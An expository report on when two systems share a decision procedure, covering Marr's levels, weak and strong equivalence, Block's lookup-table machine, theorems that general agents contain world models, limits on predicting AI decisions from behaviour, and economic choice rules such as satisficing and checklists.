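# When two AI systems use the same decision procedure: behaviour, reliability and internal mechanism

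## What a decision procedure is and what could make two the same

A decision procedure is the way a system gets from its situation to a choice. The system may be a person, a committee, a computer program or a neural network. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all needed to know when two systems share a decision procedure. They disagree about what counts as sharing one, because two systems can make exactly the same choices through different steps.

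Suppose two banks decide whether to lend by looking at three facts about an applicant: whether they have a clean repayment record, whether their income covers the repayments, and whether they have savings. The first bank gives two points for a clean record, one for sufficient income and one for savings, and lends to anyone with at least three points. The second bank checks the facts in order. It first refuses anyone without a clean record, then approves anyone left whose income covers the repayments. Finally, it approves anyone left who has savings and refuses everyone else. Three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant, and both banks make the same decision for each kind.

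| Clean record | Sufficient income | Savings | Points | Conditions checked | Decision at both banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | 2 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 2 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 3 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1 | refuse |

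The two banks give the same decision to each of the eight possible kinds of applicant, so applicants could not find a difference by comparing their letters. A programmer reading the code would see that the scoring bank adds up three numbers for every applicant, while the checklist bank decides half of the eight kinds after checking one condition. Someone without the code could look for a difference by timing the two systems, or by removing the savings files and seeing which system stops working. But these findings settle whether the banks decide in the same way only for someone who already thinks the steps matter.

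### Function, algorithm and implementation

The usual way to distinguish these kinds of sameness comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) describes three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and illustrates each with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the machine computes, and why. The register does addition, which maps a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to the single number 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, splitting them into two piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr writes that these conditions define addition. Strictly, some other operations also meet all four, such as taking the cube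 root of the sum of the cubes, but this doesn't affect his point that one can state what the register computes, and argue that it is the right thing to compute, without mentioning numerals or wiring.

At the next level down, the designer chooses how to do the computation, which means choosing a representation for the numbers and an algorithm, a step-by-step method for getting from input to output. Take 37 + 5. In ordinary numerals, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 42. In binary, the same sum is 100101 + 101 = 101010, and it takes two carries instead of one. A child who counts on her fingers from 37 uses neither method and gets 42 in five steps. The representation matters because it makes some information easy to see and other information harder to see. For example, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten when it is written in Arabic numerals, and whether it is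 a power of two when it is written in binary.

The bottom level is the physical device. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also cites a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard tic-tac-toe algorithm that cannot lose.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, because many algorithms can compute the same function and many implementations can run the same algorithm. The two banks use different algorithms to compute one function (approve if the record is clean and there is either income or savings), and a server or a clerk with a pencil could implement either algorithm. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply these levels to language models. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is about its function. The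 claim that it locates the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb is about its algorithm. The claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number is about its implementation. Linking the algorithm to the implementation in a real network requires a further theory. The leading candidate is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network.

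When several algorithms would give the same answers, Marr proposed finding out which one a system uses by studying how it fails. He argued that different algorithms tend to fail differently when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information from them. He had applied this to his own work with Tomaso Poggio. They proposed two algorithms for how people match the images from their two eyes to see depth, both based on the same account of what the visual system has to compute. Experiments on perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like their 1979 algorithm, not their 1976 one.

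### Weak and strong equivalence

Marr's levels sort descriptions of one system. To compare two systems, cognitive scientists mostly use the terms "weak equivalence" and "strong equivalence", which they associate with Zenon Pylyshyn. Philosophers were already arguing over these terms in the 1970s, as the title of Rosenberg and Mackintosh's *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974) shows. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* applies the terms to theories of a human subject. A theory is weakly equivalent to the subject if it accounts only for the input-output behaviour that experimenters observe. It is strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that generates the behaviour.

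Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more exactly. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and meet two conditions in any system able to run both. First, each intermediate state of one procedure has exactly one counterpart in the other. Second, whenever the system would go from one state to another in running the first procedure, it would make the corresponding transition in running the second.

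His example, which he takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, is a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for 6. One rule that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For the first five inputs the product is zero, so the output is n; for 6 the product is 120. Another rule ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. The two rules give the same output for every input, but only a machine running the longer one doubles n and then subtracts it. Flanagan thought it was probably too strong to require an explanation to identify the real process, and that both rules could count as explaining the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the rules are incompatible hypotheses about which states the machine passes through, so at most one of them is true.

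Under Pylyshyn's full standard, two systems must share a functional architecture as well as a matching sequence of states. Functional architecture is his term for the basic operations available to a system and the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argues that every algorithm presupposes one. Some lookup methods, for instance, depend on fetching a symbol directly by its name. A machine that keeps its symbols in a row on a tape and moves along them has no such operation, so it cannot run those methods directly. A programmer can make it mimic the missing operation with a string of simpler ones, but on Pylyshyn's account the mimicked architecture then runs the algorithm, not the original machine. A system runs an algorithm directly only if it has, for each elementary step, a basic operation with the same input-output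 behaviour.

A second scoring bank might have a computer that cannot add and has to count up one point at a time. The two banks run the same algorithm if adding is a basic operation in both, but not if counting is basic in one of them, even though both follow a rule that reads "total the points". Whether the algorithms are the same therefore depends on which operations are basic, and Pylyshyn concedes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions picks these out. He offers two partial tests. One compares how the time or effort a task takes grows as the task gets harder. The other checks whether an operation changes in a rational way with what the person believes or wants; if it does, it involves reasoning and is not basic. Both tests can show that a supposedly basic step contains smaller steps, but neither can show that the analysis has gone far enough, so a claim of strong equivalence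 is much easier to refute than to establish.

Experimenters can use timing to distinguish procedures that give the same answers. In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list, showed them one item, and timed how long they took to press a button for "on the list" or "not on the list". People who check the items one by one and stop at a match should check about half the list on average when the item is there and all of it when the item is missing, so each extra item on the list should add about twice as much time when the item is missing. Sternberg found that each extra item added the same amount of time in both cases. Pylyshyn takes this to suggest that people search the whole list even after finding the item, but notes that some disagreement persists.

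Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that Pylyshyn's standard is the wrong one for comparing people with machines, because a brain and a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, are unlikely to share an algorithm and don't need to. They rename his standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for an intermediate grade, on which two systems match to the extent that they show the same seven features of working on a problem. These include producing attempts and revising them after failure, and letting the material change the plan. This kind of match is easier to look for across very different systems, but it can hold between systems whose steps differ a great deal, so it answers a different question from Pylyshyn's. This report uses "strong equivalence" in Pylyshyn's sense.

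### Episodes and types

When the checklist bank refuses Mr Smith on a Tuesday, that single decision belongs to many types: refusals for a bad record, decisions by this bank's software, decisions based on one condition, and decisions made on a Tuesday. The refusal itself can be right or wrong, but only a type of decision, repeated over many applicants, has a success rate. Saying that Mr Smith's refusal came from a reliable process therefore involves picking a type, and a different type may have a different rate. Epistemologists call the difficulty of justifying this choice the generality problem.

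Many philosophers of mind hold that every occurrence of a mental step is some brain event, but deny that the same step is always the same kind of brain event. Buller argues that this view removes the evidence for strong equivalence. One possible reason is that if the step "compare the next item" is a different kind of brain event on each occasion, there is no reason to expect it to take equally long each time, so reaction times can't be used to count steps. Buller holds that research into people's algorithms has to be done together with research into the brain processes that carry them out.

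### Three criteria and what hangs on them

Two systems could count as having the same decision procedure by any of three criteria. They meet the behavioural criterion if they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, at a stated level of detail and within a stated tolerance. They meet the reliability criterion if the types of process they use give the same share of correct outputs over a stated range of cases. They meet the mechanism criterion if they get from input to output by the same internal steps.

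The two banks match on behaviour. They therefore also match on reliability for any given pool of applicants, since systems that always agree are right equally often. They differ in mechanism, and a third bank that read the eight answers off a printed lookup table would differ from both. Two lenders could also match on reliability alone, if each were right about nine loans in ten but wrong about different people.

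The choice of criterion affects what one can infer about a system in situations nobody has tried. Suppose both banks start to accept guarantors. The scoring bank gives one point for a guarantor, and the checklist bank adds a last condition that lets a guarantor rescue an applicant with a clean record. There are now sixteen kinds of applicant, and the banks disagree only about the person with a bad record who has income, savings and a guarantor. That person reaches three points at the scoring bank but fails the checklist bank's first condition. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from the old decisions alone. Explanations of a network's mechanism could help with this sort of forecasting across a wide range of scenarios, according to He and colleagues.

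However, knowing the steps of a procedure is not always enough to predict what a system will do. Pylyshyn describes a sealed box that emits single and double electrical blips. The double blip comes before the single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. A program that reproduced this pattern would be easy to write but would reveal almost nothing, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. A single blip is "e", a double blip is "i", and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German words instead, the regularity would disappear without any change to the wiring.

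Applying one system's test results to another raises the same issue. An auditor who has examined the scoring bank's decisions on all eight kinds of applicant has in effect examined the checklist bank's too. The auditor learns nothing about the checklist bank, however, by measuring how the scoring bank handles missing files. A developer who wants to rely on an old model's safety tests for its successor has to know whether the two models share the property that was tested.

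The procedure a bank uses also affects how it can explain a single decision. The scoring bank can truthfully tell the applicant with income and savings but a bad record that she was one point short, while the checklist bank can truthfully tell her that her record decided the matter and that it never looked at her income. Both banks would give her the same practical advice, since only a clean record would have changed the outcome, but their accounts of what happened differ. Pylyshyn, in *What has language to do with perception?*, holds that an explanation has to do more than predict or duplicate behaviour, and must identify the properties of the system that produce the behaviour and separate the fixed ones from those that vary with the task.

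Whether two decision procedures are the same matters most directly to someone reasoning about a copy of herself. If she and an exact duplicate face the same choice without any contact, she has good reason to expect the duplicate to choose as she does. Some decision theorists go further and hold that she should choose as though she were settling both choices at once. But most counterparts are not exact duplicates. If a counterpart has agreed with her on every past occasion but worked by different steps, it is unclear how much of this reasoning still applies.

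## Sameness by behaviour

The behavioural criterion becomes exact once we choose a set of inputs X, a function d that describes outputs at the chosen level of detail, and a tolerance ε. Two systems f and g are behaviourally equivalent if the distance between d(f(x)) and d(g(x)) is at most ε for every input x in X. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they differ, so ε is normally 0. For probabilities, the distance can be the absolute difference between the two numbers.

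Suppose two lenders use statistical models that estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, and approve anyone above 0.5.

| Applicant | Lender A | Lender B | Gap | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, income | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | both approve |
| Clean record, savings | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | both approve |
| Bad record, income, savings | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | both refuse |
| Bad record, income, savings, guarantor | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A approves, B refuses |

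If X contains only the first three applicants and d is the decision, the lenders are equivalent. Adding the applicant with a guarantor to X makes them different. If d is the probability, the lenders differ on the first three applicants at a tolerance of 0.05. At 0.15 they match on all four, even though their decisions on the applicant with a guarantor differ. So comparing outputs in more detail is guaranteed to be the stricter test only when the tolerance is zero.

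When the tolerance is above zero, two systems can also each match a third without matching each other. Lender C can be within 0.15 of lender B and still be 0.30 away from lender A. A developer who compares each version of a model only with the previous one could approve ten updates, each within 0.05 of the last, and end up with a model 0.5 away from the original.

If a system remembers earlier inputs, X has to contain whole input histories, since the same question can get different answers at different points in a conversation. If the systems' outputs vary at random, one answer from each cannot show whether they give each answer with the same probability. Researchers comparing people with Centaur, a language model trained on choices from psychology experiments, therefore look at the probability the model gives to each choice.

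The description of the output also must not assume anything about the mechanism. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the same motions might be a throw if they have one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they have another. Recording that two people both "threw" already involves a judgement about what went on in their heads. A purely behavioural comparison has to record motions, button presses or text.

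### Why behaviour might be enough

One argument for the behavioural criterion is that a system affects the world only through what it does. For example, the calculation behind a loan decision affects the applicant only by determining whether she gets the loan. This premise is plausible if "what it does" includes side effects such as delay and electricity use. But counting more side effects as outputs makes the criterion less behavioural in practice, because they can reveal how the system works internally. Sternberg, for instance, used response times to distinguish one way of searching a list from another.

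The argument also relies on outsiders being able to observe behaviour. Anyone with access to a system can send it inputs and record the outputs, even when its code is secret or too complicated to understand.

Another premise is that the criterion applies to anything, whatever it is made of. According to Block, Alan Turing wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover people, machines and anything else intelligent, so he defined it by behaviour. Pylyshyn's strong equivalence applies much less widely, because a brain and a computer may not share basic operations.

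The argument is weak because its first two premises are about different sets of inputs. The behaviour that affects the world includes everything a system will do in future, but people can observe only what it has done so far. Even if someone could observe all of it, the premises would show only that behaviour is important and convenient to study, not that two systems with the same behaviour reach their decisions in the same way.

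### What testing leaves open

Two systems that each read 20 yes-or-no facts and return yes or no have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. An auditor who tries 10,000 of them and finds no disagreement has 1,038,576 left to test. The systems could agree or disagree on each of those, so her results fit 2 to the power of 1,038,576 patterns of agreement and disagreement, only one of which is full agreement. Flanagan's computer, which returned 1 to 5 and then 126, is a small example of the same problem.

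The auditor's conclusion depends on how she chose her tests. If she drew 10,000 inputs independently and at random, she can be 95% confident that the systems disagree on at most about 0.03% of all inputs, or about 314 cases. That may be enough if a few disagreements are acceptable. But random testing is little help if one system has a single hidden exception, because 10,000 different random tests have just under a 1% chance of finding it. The 0.03% figure also applies only to the mix of inputs she drew from. If most real applicants have combinations of facts that were rare in her sample, the systems could disagree about them much more often.

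Language models have far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. No tester can cover a noticeable fraction of these, so anyone who draws conclusions about untested prompts must make an assumption about how the model works, such as that it treats similar prompts similarly.

No general method can decide, by reading their code, whether two programs compute the same function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Computing the same function as a given reference program is such a property.

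No method can always tell whether two programs behave alike, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Given any program P and input i, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on i, and prints 0 if that run finishes. We can also write a program R that always prints 0. Q and R behave alike exactly when P finishes on i. A method that could always compare programs could therefore always tell whether a program finishes on a given input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

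Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular pairs of programs. The table of eight applicants is a proof that the first two banks match, and economists have proved that some quite different choice rules always pick the same options. The theorem also doesn't apply if every system always stops and the number of inputs is finite, because one could in principle try them all. Both conditions hold for a neural network that reads prompts of limited length and gives a single output for each, but the number of prompts makes trying them all difficult.

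### Block's machine

Even if someone did show that two systems match on every possible input, Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), only one of them might be intelligent. He defends "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

Block's example is a machine that takes part in a typed conversation lasting an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next reply. Its replies are all sensible, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent, although it behaves like someone who is.

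Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge types only 100 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages, and the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes a similar point about machine learning, that an infinite lookup table could impersonate an agent perfectly but real models have limited memory. These limits are a good reason to doubt that any actual chatbot is a lookup table, but they matter less to Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be logically possible. Lookup tables are also practical for small problems. All 1,048,576 answers in the 20-fact example would fit in 128 kilobytes.

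Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is shown by its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. Like the man, the machine only repeats what others have given it to say. But a judge who sees only the typed words can't tell where they came from. If their origin counts as part of the machine's behaviour, two systems can give the same output for every input and still behave differently, which departs from the behavioural criterion defined above.

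Block's example is more convincing about decision procedures than about intelligence. People can reasonably disagree about whether the machine is intelligent, especially since it would have to be unimaginably large. But it is hard to deny that looking up a reply in a list is a different procedure from working out what the question means and thinking of an answer.

### Why general agents need information about their environment

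A natural reply to Block is that lookup tables are a special case, and that any system which succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have some internal structure that reflects the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each possible next state is, given every state of the environment and every action.

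They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and there are at least two actions. The agent can see the state it is in. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far, and gives one definite action. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance of success on each of these goals is at least 90% of the best achievable.

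Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and about 0.024 at depth 1,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be this competent even if its policy does not reflect that the event ever happens.

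In the proof, the agent places bets. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 35% of pushes. An experimenter gives it a choice of two goals: press the green button and have the door then open at most k times in 20 pushes, or press the red button and have it then open more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its best choice is the button for the more likely result. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a 58% chance, so red is the best choice. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a 60% chance, so green is the best choice. The experimenter sees the robot switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35.

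The estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. If δ is 0.4, pressing either button is good enough when k is 6 or 7. The switch could then come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.30 to 0.40.

The result requires the long series of subgoals. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step, its policy gives no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

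They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with anything a deployed AI system deals with.

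*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't fully see their environment. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always get at least half the best possible success rate and would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise.

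Cifuentes's result for hidden environments applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can place the right bet and then move about at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve its goal without ever being able to tell. This happens because the goals refer to the real states and nothing penalises the agent for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world at all.

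### Is the world model in the agent?

A lookup table can meet the theorem's conditions. The proof uses only the policy, so if a table gives the same action as a planning agent for every goal and history, the experimenter recovers the same probabilities from both.

The table needn't be very large to answer the experimenter's questions correctly. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If each question concerns 50 attempts, k can run from 0 to 49, which makes 100,000 questions. A table could store the correct button for each one, along with 20 × 19 = 380 entries for which way to move from each state to reach each other state. It would be optimal on all of these goals without storing any probabilities or doing any planning. Storing the 2,000 probabilities and working out the answers would usually take less memory, so training might well favour that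 approach, but the theorem doesn't depend on memory or training.

The model is "in" both the planner and the table if "in" means that someone can recover it from the agent's policy. The experimenter's method contains no facts about the environment, so the information must come from the agent. Whoever filled in the table must therefore have had the information too, just as the programmers of Block's machine must have known which replies were sensible.

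If "in" means that the agent uses the model to choose its actions, the theorem doesn't settle the question. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. To show that the agent uses it, a researcher would have to find the part of the system that represents the model, change it, and check whether the agent's choices change to match. Changing one stored probability in the planner would change its answers to many questions, but the table stores each answer separately, so it has no single value that would have this effect.

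The theorem does, however, support a limited kind of sameness. If two agents are both competent at deep goals in the same environment, the models of that environment that an experimenter recovers from them must be close to the truth and therefore close to each other. The agents share information about the world, whether or not they use it in the same way.

### What past behaviour fixes about new situations

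The theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Adapting to changes in the environment is harder. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of these changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains two of the proof's assumptions. The agent's decision must affect its success directly, not through other variables, and no single decision can be best in every version of the environment.

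Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. If two measurements always rise and fall together, an agent can predict them perfectly and do well at any goal that involves them without knowing which one causes the other. The direction of causation starts to matter when someone changes one of them from outside.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict in such a case. They assume that an AI system acts as though it has a causal model and picks the decision with the highest expected payoff under that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment, a condition they call grounding. The observer knows everything about how the system behaved there and what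 its decisions led to, but can't see the model.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Two-fifths of patients have a blood pressure reading of 1 and the rest have 0. The AI then moves to a group of patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's reading to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data equally well, with the following success rates.

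| | Original patients, either model | New patients, first model | New patients, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with the second would give them treatment 0. No amount of data about the original patients could show which model an AI has. The two AIs are behaviourally equivalent on the original patients but not on the new ones, so they differ in what they would do, unlike Block's machine and a real thinker.

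The past data still limit what the AI could believe. Among the patients whose reading was already 1, treatment 1 succeeded for two-fifths of all patients and treatment 0 for one-fifth, so these patients contribute 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage in any grounded model. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths would respond with a reading of 1, and they could move the advantage by up to 0.6 in either direction. The AI's estimate must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If nine-tenths of patients had started with a reading of 1 and contributed the same 0.2, the range would have been 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could have been sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

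Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions. Seeing the system in more environments, or knowing something about the causal structure, can help the observer rule out more decisions. If the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

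Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's model is only approximately right about the original patients, with its probabilities off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. The observer also loses information if the AI pursues something that only correlates with the patients' health.

Behaviour also reveals more about some of the AI's beliefs about its decisions than about others. Bellot and colleagues define harm as how much better a patient would have done under the alternative treatment. From the original success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, an observer can infer that the AI's estimate of the average harm from choosing treatment 1 lies between 0 and 0.4. They define a decision as fair if, according to the AI's own model, the result would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. An observer cannot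 tell from any record of behaviour whether the AI regards its decisions as perfectly fair or far from fair.

All these bounds depend on the assumption that the AI chooses as though it were maximising a payoff according to a causal model. A lookup table filled with correct treatments for the original patients could have an identical record. Without that assumption, an observer could infer nothing from the record about what the table would prescribe for a patient on the new drug.

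## Choice rules in economics that choices alone cannot tell apart

Bellot and colleagues assumed that an AI system chooses as if it were maximising a payoff. Economists have worked out exactly which choices fit that assumption, because they usually define a model of choice by the patterns it allows. If two models allow the same patterns, no record of choices can be evidence for one over the other.

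A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. A utility function gives each option a number, and it represents a person's choices if she always picks the highest-numbered option on the menu. The numbers don't have to correspond to anything in her head.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a consistency test for choices, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks x when y is available, she must never pick y when x is available. When the number of options is finite and we know which single option she picks from every menu, her choices pass this test exactly when she always picks the available option that ranks highest in some fixed ranking.

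The test is demanding. Three options make three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice, and only six of them fit a ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 patterns do. Even so, passing does not show that someone is comparing the options and taking the best one, because several other procedures always pass too.

### Satisficing

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described a procedure now known as satisficing. The lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) give the example of a car buyer who decides what she needs, looks at the cars one at a time, and buys the first that meets her needs. If none does, she goes back and buys the best one she saw.

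Suppose four options have the values w = 9, y = 8, x = 7 and z = 3. A satisficer accepts anything worth at least 6 and always looks in the order x, y, w, z, skipping whatever isn't on the menu.

| Menu | Her choice | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, w, z | x | w |
| y, w, z | y | w |
| x, y | x | y |
| x, w | x | w |
| w, z | w | w |
| x, z | x | x |

She picks x whenever it is available, y when x is missing, and w when only w and z are left. Someone maximising a utility that ranks x above y, y above w, and w above z would make the same choices, but she actually values w most. An economist who took this ranking for her preferences would conclude that replacing w with x makes her better off, when it would leave her two units worse off.

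The same thing happens with any values and any threshold, as long as the search order is fixed. Options that meet the threshold rank by their place in the search order, and the rest rank below them in order of value. If this satisficer searched in the order w, y, x, z instead, she would always pick the highest-valued option, just as a maximiser would.

If the order varies, so that she sees x first on Monday and w first on Tuesday, she picks x over w and then w over x, which violates the weak axiom. But an observer who doesn't know the order can't test for satisficing either. Dean points out that any set of choices fits, because the observer can assume that every option was good enough and that she looked first at whatever she picked. An observer who also knew the values and the threshold, for example, could refute the model by seeing her pick z over w.

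Satisficing can also be the best policy for someone who finds it costly to look. Suppose each look costs k, and f describes how likely each value is. Dean shows that, if the searcher can return to earlier options and already knows f, she should stop once she has found something worth at least u*, where

k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all values u above u*.

The right-hand side is the average gain from one more look when she already has something worth u*. If values are exponentially distributed with a mean of $4, this gain is 4e^(−u*/4). If each look costs 50 cents, u* is 4 ln 8, or about $8.32, however many options are left. A person who solved this equation and a person with a habit of accepting anything over $8.32 would search and stop in the same way.

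### Choosing by checklist

A checklist is an ordered list of desirable properties. Someone using one takes each property in turn and drops every remaining option that lacks it, unless they all do, in which case she drops nothing. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, prove that choosing this way is nearly equivalent to maximising utility, even though a checklist user never makes the trade-offs between properties that economists associate with utility.

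One of their examples has four options, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Options 3 and 4 have the first property, and options 2 and 4 have the second. From the menu {1, 2, 3}, the first property leaves only 3. From {1, 2}, neither option has the first property, so it eliminates nothing, and the second property leaves 2. The checklist picks the highest number from every menu.

A checklist always amounts to a ranking. Each option can be described by a yes or no for each property, in checklist order. Here 4 is yes-yes, 3 is yes-no, 2 is no-yes and 1 is no-no. When two options differ, the checklist eliminates the one with a "no" at the first difference, just as 49 is smaller than 52 because of its first digit. This ordering has no cycles, so the choices maximise a preference ranking.

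The converse also holds when the person distinguishes a finite number of levels of preference. Mandler and colleagues show that for n levels, the shortest checklist has k properties, where k is the smallest whole number for which 2ᵏ is at least n. Twenty properties are enough for a million levels. With infinitely many levels, the equivalence holds only under some conditions, such as finite menus, which is why it is only "nearly" exact.

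The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd had contrasted simple rules like these, which they call "fast and frugal" heuristics, with utility maximisation. Mandler and colleagues reply that checklists are a fast and frugal way of maximising utility. This is right as a claim about choices, but it is less clear that people could use the shortest checklists, because they would have to recognise the properties listed. For example, a property shared by only the second- and fourth-best cars may not correspond to anything a buyer can see. Mandler and colleagues note that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use.

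The properties must also stay the same from one menu to the next. A shopper who first looks for cameras on the top shelf might buy different cameras from two shops that have identical stock but shelve it differently, so her choices need not fit any ranking of cameras.

### Shortlisting in two stages

Some procedures can be detected from people's choices. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study people who use one criterion to make a shortlist and another to choose from it. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work, x, y and z. She looks at traffic first, but she can compare only y and z, and y has less traffic. She then takes the shortest remaining route. Of the three, z is the shortest and y is the longest.

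| Routes open | After comparing traffic | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | x |
| y, z | y | y |
| x, z | x, z | z |
| x, y, z | x, y | x |

Someone choosing among three routes takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. When all three routes are open, she takes x, because y eliminates z, the only route she would choose over x.

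Such cycles are common. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden in which 64% of subjects chose in a cycle at least once among three options. They also cite a study of grey jays that had to go down a tube for raisins. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 centimetres down the tube to two at 42, and two at 42 to three at 56, but none preferred one at 28 to three at 56.

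The shortlisting model still rules out many patterns. If y beats each of the other routes when only two are open, neither traffic nor length can eliminate it, so the commuter must also choose y when all three are open. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit the model exactly when they meet two conditions. First, an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the combined menu. The second condition is a weakened form of Samuelson's axiom. If someone chooses x when only x and y are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that includes y, she can't choose y from any menu that contains both and is part of the larger one.

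For three options, we can count how many of the 24 patterns each procedure allows.

| Procedure | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Maximising a ranking | 6 |
| Satisficing in a fixed order | 6 |
| Choosing by checklist | 6 |
| Two-stage shortlisting | 12 |
| Satisficing in an order that can vary with the menu | 24 |

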